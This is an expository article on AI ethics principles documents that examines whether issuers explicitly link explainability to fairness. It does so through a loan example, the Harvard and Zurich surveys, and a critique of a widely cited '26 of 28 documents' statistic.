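# AI ethics principles and the link between explainability and fairness

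## What AI principles documents are, and how explainability can be tied to fairness

An AI principles document is a statement in which an organisation sets out how people ought to build, use or govern artificial intelligence (AI) in general, rather than one product or industry. It usually has no legal force. Governments, companies, international bodies, trade unions and campaign groups have issued hundreds of them since about 2016, under titles such as "principles", "guidelines", "charter" and "declaration". Most issuers ask for AI that people can understand, and most ask for AI that is fair. Researchers often cite these two facts together as agreement that fair AI has to be explainable, but that conclusion also requires passages in which issuers link explainability to fairness.

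### Who writes the documents

Ryan and Stahl (2021) read 91 of these documents for *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*. The documents ranged in length from one page to more than 266, and their intended readers ranged from software developers to society as a whole. Ryan and Stahl treat the documents as guidance and point out that anyone who follows them must still obey the law.

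The *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) is a large catalogue compiled by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that studies automated decision-making. It sorts documents by what the issuer can do to anyone who ignores them. A binding agreement comes from a body that can punish a breach, such as a professional association or a certifier that can withdraw its certificate. In a voluntary commitment, the issuer promises to follow certain rules but names no penalty. A recommendation, such as a campaign group's list of demands or an expert panel's report, tells others what to do. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reports that only ten of more than 160 documents in the catalogue had practical means of enforcement. Companies mostly made voluntary commitments, and state bodies mainly addressed recommendations to public administrators.

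What counts as an AI ethics guideline is partly a matter of choice, so two totals may differ because they use different definitions. AlgorithmWatch left out adopted laws because laws are binding by definition. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) used a wider definition that includes policy frameworks, practical tools and legal landmarks, and collected 200 documents from 37 countries. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) covers 13 texts from bodies such as the European Union (EU) and the United Nations, including the EU's AI Act, which is legally binding.

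### How their number grew

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder of science, issued an early set of principles for robotics in 2011. One was that people should be able to tell when they are dealing with a machine. Most AI principles documents are more recent, and of the 84 that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) gathered at ETH Zurich, 88 per cent appeared after 2016.

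In 2017 a conference at Asilomar in California produced a set of AI principles, and UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, published ten of its own. Google and the software company SAP followed in 2018. Jessica Fjeld, a Harvard researcher who was collecting the texts at the time, recalled that in early 2018 a new set seemed to arrive "every other day". She said this in the Berkman Klein Center's interview *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020). The European Commission's expert group on AI published its ethics guidelines in 2019.

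*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a statistical yearbook from Stanford University, counts 117 AI principles documents published between 2015 and 2020. Research and professional organisations were among the first to publish them, but by 2020 companies had published more than any other kind of issuer. Technology firms' output peaked in 2018. AlgorithmWatch reported 173 entries in its database in April 2020, though its search page gives 167. It stopped taking submissions in April 2024, when it could no longer maintain the database.

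### A refused loan

Four terms recur in these documents, and a single example can define them. A woman asks a bank for a loan, and software turns her down. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou et al., 2022) uses lending as an example of how such software works. The bank has records of past borrowers' debts and occupations, and of whether they repaid. A learning algorithm searches those records for the rule that best predicts repayment, and the bank applies the rule to the new applicant. If her predicted risk is above the bank's limit, the software rejects her.

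*Transparency* is openness about the system. The bank tells the applicant that software made the decision, what data it used, roughly how it works and who is responsible for it. Ryan and Stahl distinguish the transparency of the technology from that of the organisation behind it, and a bank can disclose much about one and little about the other.

*Explainability* means that people can be given an understandable account of how the system works or why it reached a result. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant, "Your monthly debts take up more than half of your income, and the system would have approved you at 40 per cent." A bank could be transparent by publishing all its code even if nobody on its staff could give that explanation. Drafters also use "explicability", "intelligibility", "interpretability" and "understandability", sometimes as synonyms and sometimes with slightly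 different meanings. Ryan and Stahl listed several of these terms separately because different documents discuss them separately.

*Outcome fairness* is fairness in what people receive, including the absence of discrimination between groups. Different ways of measuring it can give conflicting results. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and the bank approves 600 of the men and 420 of the women. The bank fails the test of statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups. The women's approval rate is 70 per cent of the men's, and in hiring, US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 80 per cent as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose also that 700 of the men and 500 of the women would have repaid, and that the bank approved 560 of those men and 400 of those women. The bank then passes the test of equality of opportunity, which requires equal approval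 rates among those who would repay, because that rate is 80 per cent for both sexes. An issuer who writes only that "AI should be fair" has not specified which test to apply.

*Procedural fairness* is fairness in how the bank reaches its decision, including the applicant's chance to contest it. Kirat and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Xiang and Raji, note that computer scientists tend to apply the term to the inputs, asking which facts about a person drove the prediction and whether any of them stood in for something like sex or race. Lawyers apply it to the rules and institutions around the software. For the applicant, the first sense concerns whether her part-time job counted against her, and the second whether anyone at the bank will hear her objection.

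### Listing both principles, and linking them

Suppose the bank's code of AI ethics has seven headings, of which the second is "Transparency" and the fifth is "Fairness". This is co-occurrence, meaning that two principles appear in the same document, whether or not the text connects them. A reader can't tell from the headings whether the bank thinks the two are related. The bank may want transparency for quite different reasons, such as two that Ryan and Stahl collected, which are that engineers can trace a harm to its cause and that consumers can decide sensibly whether to share their data. The bank could also follow either principle without the other. It could explain to the applicant, clearly and truthfully, that it lends less to women, or it could treat her exactly as it treats men but never tell her why it refused her.

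An explicit link is a passage where the issuer says that explainability or transparency serves fairness, is necessary for it, or is part of it. Three such links matter, and they rest on different reasoning.

The *detection claim* is that people need explanations to find out whether a system discriminates. For example, an auditor might learn from an explanation that the software marks down part-time workers. Because more women than men work part-time, this rule leads to fewer loans for women even though it never mentions sex. But unequal outcomes can sometimes be found without an explanation. The gap between 420 and 600 approvals was visible in a table of decisions sorted by sex. An explanation can add the cause of the gap, which sometimes decides a legal case. In US employment law, as Kirat and colleagues describe it, a plaintiff who complains of unequal effects must identify the particular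 rule or practice that produced them. Europe has no equivalent requirement.

The *contest claim* is that people need explanations to challenge decisions about them. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that an unpaid debt lowered her score. If the debt belongs to someone else with the same name, she can send proof and ask the bank to decide again. Without the explanation, she would not know what to dispute. But the explanation helps her only if somebody at the bank has the power to reverse the decision.

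The *constitutive claim* is that receiving reasons is itself part of fair treatment. Unlike the other two claims, it applies even when there is no discrimination to detect and no error to contest. Suppose the bank's records are correct, the software treats men and women alike on every test, and an appeal would certainly fail. Under the constitutive claim, the bank still owes the applicant its reasons.

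The claims also call for different explanations. An auditor needs an explanation of the whole model and does not need to contact the applicant. An applicant who wants to appeal needs the reasons for her own refusal, in terms she can dispute, before the deadline. Under the constitutive claim, she must be given the actual reasons, even if she can do nothing with them. A bank that meets one of these requirements may not meet the other two, so it matters which one the issuer of a principles document had in mind.

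### How strictly the link is worded

Ryan and Stahl found that the tone of the documents ranged from "must do" to "if possible". Explicit links between explainability and fairness vary in the same way and can be sorted into three grades. In a mention, the issuer notes the connection but asks for nothing. In a recommendation, the issuer asks for explanations but does not require them. In a condition, the issuer rules out using the system unless the explanation is available. The invented sentences below show how each of the three links might read at each grade in a document about lending.

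| | Mention | Recommendation | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection claim | Explanations can help a lender notice discrimination. | Lenders should choose explainable systems so that auditors can look for discrimination. | No lender may use a system unless its explanations allow auditors to check it for discrimination. |
| Contest claim | An explanation can help an applicant to appeal. | Lenders should explain a refusal so that the applicant can appeal. | No lender may use a system unless it can explain each refusal well enough for the applicant to appeal. |
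| Constitutive claim | Giving reasons is part of treating an applicant fairly. | As part of fair treatment, lenders should give reasons wherever they can. | A refusal without reasons is unfair, and no lender may use a system that leaves applicants without them. |

The grades measure only wording. A mild recommendation from a regulator may change what banks do more than a condition in a voluntary code, which binds nobody.

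Firm wording also does not guarantee a clear link between explainability and fairness. "No bank may use AI that is not transparent and fair" is a strict condition, but it sets two requirements without linking them. By contrast, "Where practical, an explanation may help an applicant to show that the bank's record of her debts is wrong" states the contest claim exactly but does not oblige the bank to do anything.

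Real documents contain such mixtures. In Ryan and Stahl's summary, UNI Global Union's 2017 text tells developers that they need to ensure transparency because it protects human rights, privacy, dignity, autonomy and well-being. The demand is firm and comes with a reason, but the list doesn't name fairness. One reader might think it is implied, since freedom from discrimination is a human right, while another would record a link only to other values. The sentence is compatible with the detection, contest and constitutive claims but doesn't state any of them.

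### Two questions about the documents

The first question is how often issuers explicitly link explainability and fairness, which of the three links they make, and how strictly they word it. Answering it requires reading the passages, not just lists of headings.

Existing counts of AI principles can show how often documents include the same principles, but not whether the documents link them. Researchers have mostly sorted passages into categories and then counted the documents in which each category appears. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 documents in this way, and Jobin and colleagues did the same with 84. Suppose that 90 documents out of 100 call for transparency and 80 call for fairness. At least 70 must call for both, because only ten lack the first and only twenty lack the second. But the number that explicitly link the two could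 be anywhere from none to 80.

Any agreement among these documents may also reflect the views of a narrow group. In *The Proliferation of AI Ethics Principles*, Dotan (2021) points out that the great majority come from North America and Europe, that men wrote most of them, and that the people affected by AI decisions probably had little say. Someone refused a loan, for example, most likely had no part in writing the bank's principles.

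## The Harvard survey of 36 documents

In January 2020, Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society reported a "growing consensus" among 36 principles documents. They grouped what the documents had in common into eight themes, including "transparency and explainability" and "fairness and non-discrimination". Nearly every document touches on both of these. The team did not count how often issuers connect the two, but they point out several passages in their commentary where an issuer does.

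The survey team began by asking how similar the documents were. Fjeld told the Berkman Klein Center that she kept seeing the same vocabulary in each new text without knowing how much real similarity there was, and that she wanted a way to measure it. Hilligoss (2019), a co-author of the survey, wrote in *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project* that the team wondered whether the documents were wildly divergent or had enough in common to suggest shared norms. To answer that, the team only needed to record which principles each document contains.

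### How the team chose the documents

Fjeld and colleagues used a purposive sample, choosing documents by judgment rather than at random, to include prominent texts from a range of issuers and regions. The issuers include governments, companies, advocacy groups and coalitions of several kinds of organisation. Language limited the choice because the team could code only documents its members could read, in the original or in translation. The documents come from Europe, North America, Latin America, the Middle East, and East and South Asia, but none comes from Africa.

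The percentages describe these 36 documents and cannot be generalised to the hundreds of others. Each document accounts for 2.8 percentage points, so replacing three of them could have changed a result by about eight points. The survey's choice of prominent documents also favours issuers that already have the staff and reputation to attract notice.

The set was still growing in June 2019, when Hilligoss described a draft with 32 documents and up to 80 pieces of information on each, including the issuer, date, intended audience and geographical scope. The draft already had the same eight themes as the final version, so the team must have fitted the last few documents into themes drawn from the earlier ones.

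### From passages to percentages

Individual team members read the documents and coded them by hand. A reader might mark one passage as a call for human review of automated decisions and another as a call for representative data. The team then merged codes with similar meanings into 47 principles and sorted these into the eight themes.

Some of the merged principles are broad. One is "non-discrimination and prevention of bias", so a passage about biased data counts towards it even if the issuer never mentions discrimination. Fjeld and colleagues define explainability as putting technical concepts and a system's outputs into a form that people can understand and evaluate. Transparency means building and running systems so that people can oversee them. Fairness means equitable and impartial treatment of the people whose data a system uses.

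A document counts towards a theme if it contains at least one of that theme's principles. Besides transparency and explainability themselves, the transparency theme includes:

- open source data and algorithms
- open government procurement
- a right to information
- notification when a person is interacting with an AI
- notification when an AI makes a decision about a person
- regular reporting

The fairness theme has six principles: non-discrimination, fairness, equality, representative and high-quality data, inclusiveness in design and inclusiveness in impact. A company that promised only to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot, and to consult a diverse group of designers, would therefore count towards both the explainability and fairness themes.

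| | Level | Share of documents | Number out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Theme | 100% | 36 |
| Transparency and explainability | Theme | 94% | 34 |
| Non-discrimination | Principle | 89% | 32 |
| Explainability | Principle | 78% | 28 |
| Transparency | Principle | 72% | 26 |
| Fairness | Principle | 56% | 20 |

Single principles appear in fewer documents than themes do. All 36 documents count towards the fairness theme, but the team did not find the principle of fairness itself in 16 of them. Those 16 contain at least one of the theme's other five principles. Eight documents lack explainability, but six of these still count towards the transparency theme.

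All 36 documents include the fairness theme, so the 34 that include the transparency theme have both. For individual principles, the published percentages give only a range for how many documents include any two of them. Explainability and non-discrimination appear together in 24 to 28 documents, and explainability and fairness in 12 to 20.

Principles this common would often appear together by chance. If issuers had chosen each principle independently, at the rates in the table, about 25 documents would still contain both explainability and non-discrimination, and about 16 would contain both explainability and fairness. An overlap of that size does not show that drafters saw a connection. Researchers have also cited a figure of 26 out of 28 documents that treat explainability and fairness together, but these percentages alone are not enough to derive it.

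### The links that the authors recorded

Fjeld and colleagues record links between themes in their commentary on each one. They write that transparency connects to several other themes, including fairness and non-discrimination. As an example, they cite the German government's 2018 AI strategy, in which the government claims that people can tell whether a decision is biased only if they can examine its basis.

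They find a similar connection in *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a policy paper that the European Commission issued in April 2018. The Commission wrote that developers should build AI so that humans can understand the basis of its actions, to increase transparency and "minimise the risk of bias or error". This is a recommendation on the scale of wording from mention to condition. The Commission did not explain how understanding reduces bias, but presumably people who understand a system can spot and correct its bias.

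That sentence is about bias, and Fjeld and colleagues read it as a link to non-discrimination. Their merged principle allows this, but the Commission distinguished bias from discrimination. Its next paragraph lists "bias and discrimination" among the risks of AI, with a footnote tracing bias to training data. A system can be biased in that sense without treating any group worse than another, for example by overestimating everyone's risk of default. The link to discrimination is therefore plausible but partly Fjeld and colleagues' own interpretation.

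Elsewhere in the same paper, the Commission mentioned the two principles together without linking them. It listed fairness and algorithmic transparency among the topics for its future ethics guidelines, along with safety, security, social inclusion and the future of work. It also said that AI tools sold to consumers need to be "fair, transparent and compliant with consumer legislation". A search for the two words would find both of these sentences as easily as it finds the sentence about bias.

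Another of the 36 documents links explainability to fairness in two places. Twomey (2018), in *Building on the Hamburg Statement and The G20 Roadmap For Digitalization*, proposed principles for AI in the workplace for the T20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20 governments. Under the heading "Transparency" he argues that workers and customers need to know how AI systems operate so that they can understand decisions, and that their involvement "will help identify potential bias, errors and unintended outcomes". This is the detection claim, with the people affected by the system doing the detecting. They may notice things that an outside auditor would miss, such as a scheduling program that penalises anyone who collects children from school. But one worker usually sees only a few decisions, which makes it hard to spot a pattern across a whole workforce.

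Twomey also links explainability to fairness through the right to contest decisions. In a passage on the use of workers' data, he calls the right to understand and appeal against a decision "essential" for protecting workers from inaccurate data and discriminatory decisions. He wants the appeal to cover both the reasoning and the data behind the decision. "Essential" is much firmer than "will help", although he does not say that employers may not use a system without such a right.

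Yet Twomey does not mention explanations in his principle on fairness, where he asks employers to test their systems regularly for bias by gender, race, age and other characteristics. As a compromise with companies that want to protect their code, he also suggests that they disclose only enough for outsiders to assess the effects of their algorithms. So although Twomey links explanations to discrimination, he relies mainly on testing to detect discrimination.

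The fourth document is an ethical charter on AI in the courts, issued by the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a body of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. Fjeld and colleagues cite the charter in a footnote to their discussion of transparency. One of its principles is titled "transparency, impartiality and fairness", which the Council of Europe summarises as making data processing methods accessible and understandable, and authorising external audits.

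This is the weakest of the four links. The title of the CEPEJ principle names both fairness and transparency, but the summary covers only transparency. External audits fit the detection claim, though the summary doesn't explain the connection. CEPEJ also has a separate principle of non-discrimination, so "fairness" in this title probably means something closer to the even-handedness expected of a court.

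Two other documents are borderline. Fjeld and colleagues cite the Toronto Declaration, which human rights groups launched in 2018, for the view that people need explainability to scrutinise how AI affects individuals and groups. They present this as a link to accountability, although the declaration is mainly about discrimination. They also quote the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's expert group, whose members treat the ability to contest decisions as part of fairness, but Fjeld and colleagues do not bring explainability into that discussion.

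The four clearer cases make up 11 per cent of the 36 documents, and all six make up 17 per cent. At least 24 documents, or two thirds, contain both explainability and non-discrimination. Fjeld and colleagues coded principles and picked out links only to illustrate a point, so four and six are minimum figures, and other documents may also link explainability to non-discrimination.

For the same reason, the six documents are not a fair sample of those that contain links. None comes from a company, for instance, and most come from European public bodies. That may reflect who writes such passages, or just which examples were convenient to quote. The reasons given in these documents may not be representative either. The detection claim is the most common in the four clearer cases, the contest claim appears only in Twomey's brief, and none of the four issuers clearly makes the constitutive claim.

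### How coding can hide a link

Twomey's sentence about appeals shows how coding can lose the link between principles. A reader might code it as a right to information, an ability to appeal, and non-discrimination, which belong to three different themes. The table of results would then show that his document contains all three principles, but not that he wants the right to understand and appeal *because* it protects workers from discrimination. A document that listed the same three principles under separate headings, with no reasons, would get identical entries.

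The percentages can hide joint headings in the same way. One of the 36 documents, *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, published in 2019 by Japan's Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI, lists "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency" as the sixth of its seven principles. Those three words belong to three themes in the Harvard scheme, so the percentages don't show that the council combined them. The heading alone does not give a reason for combining them, so it would not count as an explicit link, but it is at least as strong a sign of a link as the title of the CEPEJ principle.

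The Japanese council also connected public understanding with fairness in its principle on education, which recommended teaching people about bias in data and about the fairness issues that arise when organisations use AI. Such teaching gives people general knowledge of AI, though, and would not help a rejected applicant learn why a particular system turned her down.

Fjeld and colleagues report the clearest case themselves. The EU expert group divides fairness into a substantive side and a procedural side, which correspond to outcome fairness and procedural fairness. The survey discusses the substantive side under its fairness principle and the procedural side under "ability to appeal", which belongs to the accountability theme.

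Placing the passage under accountability was reasonable, because it is about appeals. But a reader who looks only at the fairness theme will find the expert group's view of outcome fairness and miss its view of procedural fairness. The missed part matters for explainability, because the expert group goes on to ask for explicable decision processes so that people can contest them.

The coding scheme probably hides some kinds of link more than others. An issuer who makes the detection claim usually mentions bias or discrimination, which a coder will place in the fairness theme. Its link to explainability then connects two themes, and the Harvard team may notice it when writing about either. An issuer who makes the contest claim writes about appeals, redress or human review, which the scheme puts under accountability or human control of technology. If the issuer regards them as a matter of fairness,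 that view is easily lost. The constitutive claim is also easy to miss, because a sentence such as "people deserve reasons for decisions about them" looks like a plain call for explainability.

Fjeld and colleagues warn that their scheme is partial and subjective. Other researchers could have chosen different themes or put the same passage under a different theme. For example, if Fjeld and colleagues had placed the ability to appeal under fairness, procedural fairness would have been part of the theme that all 36 documents share. The agreement they call a "normative core" therefore depends partly on how they sorted the texts into eight themes.

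The survey records whether each of 47 principles appears in each of 36 documents, which makes 1,692 entries. Counting links between principles would have needed a different grid, with 1,081 entries per document to cover every possible pair. For explainability and fairness alone, the eight principles in the transparency theme and the six in the fairness theme form 48 pairs, or 1,728 entries across the 36 documents, about the size of the original grid. But the judgments would be harder, because the coder would have to decide whether the issuer had really connected the two principles, and on what grounds.

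## The claim that 26 of 28 documents treat the two together

A count based on an early draft of the Harvard survey has been used as evidence that organisations connect explainability with fairness. It appears in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely cited review by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, published in *Information Fusion* in 2020. The review covers about 400 publications on techniques for making AI systems understandable. In a late chapter on principles documents, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues report that 28 of 32 documents include explainability and that 26 of those 28 also discuss fairness. They infer that organisations "usually consider both aspects together when implementing Responsible AI".

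Fairness is so common in AI principles documents that almost any other principle would overlap with it heavily. The figure of 26 out of 28, or 93 per cent, is therefore evidence of a link between explainability and fairness only if documents that include explainability include fairness more often than other documents do.

### Where the numbers come from

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite a 2019 map of 32 documents by Fjeld, Hilligoss and four co-authors, and did not code the documents themselves. The map is the draft that Hilligoss announced in June 2019. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues finished their preprint in December 2019, a month before Fjeld and colleagues completed the final report on 36 documents.

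The draft was a chart. Hilligoss promised that a dataset and a paper on the team's assumptions and methods would follow that summer, but the paper did not come out until the following year. The reviewers therefore probably counted entries on the chart without the definitions the Harvard team later published.

This makes it hard to know what the 28 documents have in common. If the reviewers counted the whole theme of transparency and explainability, the 28 may include documents whose issuers asked only that people be told when a machine is in use. The reviewers also call explainability a "crucial component" of all 28, but a chart entry shows only that the topic appears in a document.

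The fairness counts raise a similar doubt. By the reviewers' count, at least two of the draft's 32 documents did not include fairness, yet all 36 documents in the final survey have the fairness theme. The Harvard team may have recoded or dropped some documents between the two versions, or the reviewers may have counted something narrower than the theme. Either way, the draft's counts are not reliable for the final survey.

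### The missing total

To test the inference, a reader needs to know how many of the 32 documents include fairness. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do not give that number, and Hilligoss's announcement has no totals by theme. It states only that many documents cover all eight themes and every document covers at least a few.

From the published numbers, between 81 and 94 per cent of the documents include fairness. Of the 32 documents, 28 include explainability, and 26 of those also include fairness. Anywhere from none to all of the other four may include it, so the total is between 26 and 30. The rate of 93 per cent among documents with explainability might therefore be well above the overall rate, or slightly below it.

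If the two principles were unrelated, fairness would appear in the 28 documents with explainability at the same rate as in all 32. The expected overlap would be 28 × 26/32, or 22.75, if 26 of the 32 documents include fairness, and 28 × 30/32, or 26.25, if 30 do. The actual overlap is 26.

The probability of an overlap of 26 or more arising by chance depends on how many of the 32 documents include fairness. If 26 documents chosen at random included it, all 26 would be among the 28 with explainability about once in 2,400 times. The table repeats the calculation for each possible number of documents with fairness.

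| Documents without explainability that include fairness | All documents that include fairness | Overlap expected by chance | Probability of 26 or more by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 26 of 32 (81%) | 22.75 | 0.04% |
| 1 of 4 | 27 of 32 (84%) | 23.6 | 0.8% |
| 2 of 4 | 28 of 32 (88%) | 24.5 | 7% |
| 3 of 4 | 29 of 32 (91%) | 25.4 | 34% |
| 4 of 4 | 30 of 32 (94%) | 26.25 | 100% |

If 26 or 27 documents in total included fairness, there is a real association, because issuers who left out explainability mostly left out fairness too. If the total was 28, the evidence is weak. If it was 29 or 30, the overlap is not evidence of an association. With a total of 30, an overlap of at least 26 is certain, since only two documents lack fairness. The inference therefore depends on the four documents without explainability, which the reviewers do not discuss.

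The total was probably high, since the Harvard team's final survey found fairness in every document. That is only a hint, because the documents and perhaps the definitions had changed by then.

Even a total of 26 could be explained more simply by document length than by a link between the two principles. Longer documents have room for more principles, so four short documents, each on a few topics, could easily lack both explainability and fairness while the longer ones included both. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare documents of similar length or breadth, and a sample with only four documents in one group is too small for that.

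### The same figure with a different citation

*Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023), a paper on the limits of explanation techniques, repeats the figure of 26 out of 28 but cites the final Harvard report for it. Pi's sentence closely resembles the review's and shares the phrase "when implementing Responsible AI", and the next sentence cites the review. Pi most likely took the figure from the review and credited the Harvard survey, but cited its later version.

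Pi leaves out the total of 32 documents, without which a reader cannot work out how much overlap to expect by chance. Pi also makes the conclusion stronger. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues wrote that organisations consider the two aspects together, whereas Pi writes that the documents emphasise them together. Pi offers this as an example of how guidelines stress the "instrumental role" of explanations in fairness, meaning that explanations help to bring fairness about, as in the detection claim and the contest claim. Pi thus uses a count of documents that contain both principles as evidence for an explicit link between them.

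Pi goes on to question whether current explanation techniques can support the link between explainability and fairness, and its closing remarks criticize the lack of a well-established mechanism connecting explainability with other goals. The statistic describes what the documents' issuers supposedly believe, while Pi's doubts are about whether they are right.

The final survey finds the principle of explainability in 28 of 36 documents. The draft's figure was 28 of 32, and the match may be a coincidence, but because of it a reader who checked Pi's citation might at first think the number was correct. Whether 26 of the 28 documents in the final survey also cover fairness depends on what the reader counts as fairness.

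If we count the fairness theme, the figure should be 28 out of 28, because all 36 documents have it. Although higher than 26 out of 28, this figure is not evidence that organisations consider fairness and explainability together. The fairness theme also appears in every document that covers privacy, safety and security, or professional responsibility, so by the review's reasoning, organisations would consider fairness together with all of these. When every document has a theme, there are none without it to compare, so we can't tell whether it is linked to any other theme.

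If the reader instead counts only the principle that the Harvard team labelled "fairness", the figure cannot be 26, because only 20 documents contain it. Between 12 and 20 documents contain both that principle and explainability, with about 16 expected by chance.

The published percentages allow a strong positive association between the two principles, a strong negative one or none. An overlap of 20, the top of that range, would mean that 71 per cent of the documents with explainability also had the fairness principle, and none of the eight without explainability did. An overlap of 12, the bottom, would mean that 43 per cent of the documents with explainability had it and all eight of the others did, so issuers who asked for explainability would have been less likely than others to ask for fairness. If the principles were unrelated, an overlap of 18 or more would occur about 6 per cent of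 the time, and an overlap of 19 or more less than 1 per cent of the time.

In the final survey, non-discrimination is the only principle that appears in enough documents (32) to make an overlap of 26 out of 28 possible. That overlap would be unremarkable, because chance alone would produce about 25.

### What the reviewers could reasonably conclude

The review's claim is easier to defend if "consider both aspects together" means only that organisations usually include both explainability and fairness in their AI principles. At least 26 of the draft's 32 entries include both, whatever the total for fairness. This is useful to a company deciding what its own code should cover, because a code with only one of the two would be unusual.

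Two of the reviewers, Richard Benjamins and Alberto Barbado, had seen this in practice at Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company where they work. In 2018 the company published four AI principles: fair AI, transparent and explainable AI, human-centric AI, and privacy and security by design. *Responsible AI by Design in Practice* (Benjamins, Barbado and Sierra, 2019) describes a single method for applying all four, which includes questions for developers to answer, software tools, training and a system for assigning responsibility. Anyone who builds a model at Telefónica therefore has to consider its fairness and its explainability in the same exercise.

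Telefónica's principles, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues chose as their example of AI principles, cover both fairness and explainability but do not explicitly link them. Under fair AI, Telefónica asks that its systems not discriminate by race, religion, gender, disability or other personal conditions, and that developers consider a model's impact as well as its error rate. Under transparent and explainable AI, it asks that people know when they are dealing with a machine, what data it uses and for what purpose, and to some degree how it reached its conclusions. Neither principle includes the idea that an explanation could help someone find or challenge discrimination.

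There is also a plausible reason why so many issuers would choose both principles without connecting them. Benjamins (2020), in *Towards organizational guidelines for the responsible use of AI*, advises organisations to narrow down the long list of possible principles in three steps:

- leave to governments the matters that only they can deal with, such as autonomous weapons and the future of work
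- concentrate on harms that arise as unintended side effects
- decide whether to cover every aspect of a system or only the problems specific to AI

Bias and lack of explainability both remain after all three steps. A single organisation can act on them, they are usually unintended, and Benjamins classes fairness and explainability as specific to AI, while safety, security and privacy apply to a system as a whole. Telefónica left safety and robustness out of its principles on similar grounds. An organisation that followed this advice would have both explainability and fairness on its short list even if it had never thought about how one affects the other.

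Borrowing would have the same effect. According to Benjamins, Telefónica's departments drew up the company's principles from existing literature and the needs of its industry. If many issuers work this way, pairings common in early documents will recur in later ones, and each new document will add less independent evidence than the count implies. Benjamins draws a more cautious conclusion from the Harvard survey than the review does. He cites it for "general agreement" about which principles are relevant, which counts of principles can support.

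Barredo Arrieta and colleagues have another argument that explainability and fairness are "intertwined". They make the detection claim themselves, saying that explanation techniques can help a designer notice when a harmless-looking input, such as a postcode in credit scoring, stands in for a protected characteristic. This argument rests on technical research, and it may be correct even if no issuer of a principles document has ever thought of it. But their description of the documents suggests that the documents usually treat the two separately. They write that explainability "normally appears inside its own principle", and they present linking it to the others as their task.

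A document can link explainability to fairness only if it covers both, so if the reviewers read the chart correctly, at most 26 of the 32 documents in the draft contain such a link. Of the other six, four lack explainability and two lack fairness. The counts give no minimum, and the 26 would include even a document warning that easily explained models can be less fair to minorities.

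## The Zurich survey of 84 documents and the larger counts that followed

In 2019 Jobin and colleagues at ETH Zurich surveyed 84 principles documents and found that 73 call for transparency and 68 for justice and fairness. They also sorted the reasons issuers give for each principle and the means issuers propose for achieving it, with numbered references to the documents behind each. Counting those references gives seven documents that present transparency as a way to achieve fairness, about one in ten of the 68.

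### How the team found and coded the documents

Jobin and colleagues searched in stages because no database of AI principles documents existed when they began. Four web pages that collect links gave them 27 documents. Google searches for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", added 28. The team found another 17 by following citations, and 12 more came out before the search ended on 23 April 2019. They accepted texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek if an institution had issued them and they took an ethical position on AI. They left out laws and academic articles.

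One researcher read the documents and attached 3,457 labels to passages, and 1,180 of those labels concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted these into 11 groups. No group appears in all 84 documents, but five appear in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

The groups are broad, like the Harvard themes. Transparency covers communication and disclosure as well as explainability and interpretability. Justice includes diversity, accessibility, redress and the distribution of benefits, along with bias and discrimination.

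Between 57 and 68 of the 84 documents contain both principles, and about 59 would do so by chance.

### Why issuers want transparency

According to Jobin and colleagues, issuers present transparency mainly as a way to minimise harm and improve AI. Some want it for legal reasons or to build trust, and a few connect it with dialogue, participation and democracy. Their list of reasons does not include fairness.

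The survey's references cite twelve documents for trust, ten for reducing harm and improving AI, six for legal benefits and six for democracy, which puts the reasons in a slightly different order. These add up to only 24 documents because some issuers give more than one reason. The survey cites no reason for the other 49 of the 73 documents that call for transparency. Those issuers may have given none, or the researchers may have cited only the clearest examples.

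Fairness could still be part of what issuers mean by harm. Jobin and colleagues report that issuers interpret harm mostly as discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. The survey cites two documents both for wanting transparency to reduce harm and for treating discrimination as a harm. They are a 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, and the 2017 draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE. Their issuers may have had the detection claim in mind, but citations in separate paragraphs can't establish that. An issuer might worry about discrimination caused by poor data and want transparency for a different purpose, such as tracing the cause of an accident.

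Jobin and colleagues suggest one reason transparency is so common. Some philosophers regard it as "pro-ethical", meaning that it helps or hinders other ethical principles rather than being one itself. On this view, anyone who calls for transparency wants it for the sake of something else, which could be fairness. But an issuer that never mentions fairness may want it for safety or customer trust.

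One issuer, the American advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, doubted that people need to understand AI to trust it. It suggested ensuring that AI meets public expectations instead of demanding that it be understandable.

### Recounting the means to fairness

Jobin and colleagues also cover the link from the justice side by sorting the ways issuers propose to promote justice into five groups. The table gives the number of documents they cite for each group, counting each document at most once per group.

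| Means to justice and fairness | Documents cited | Share of the 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Wider changes, such as government action, a more diverse workforce or public involvement | 29 | 43% |
| Testing, monitoring and auditing | 9 | 13% |
| The rule of law and rights to appeal, redress or remedy | 9 | 13% |
| Technical solutions, such as standards | 7 | 10% |
| Transparency, including information and public awareness | 7 | 10% |

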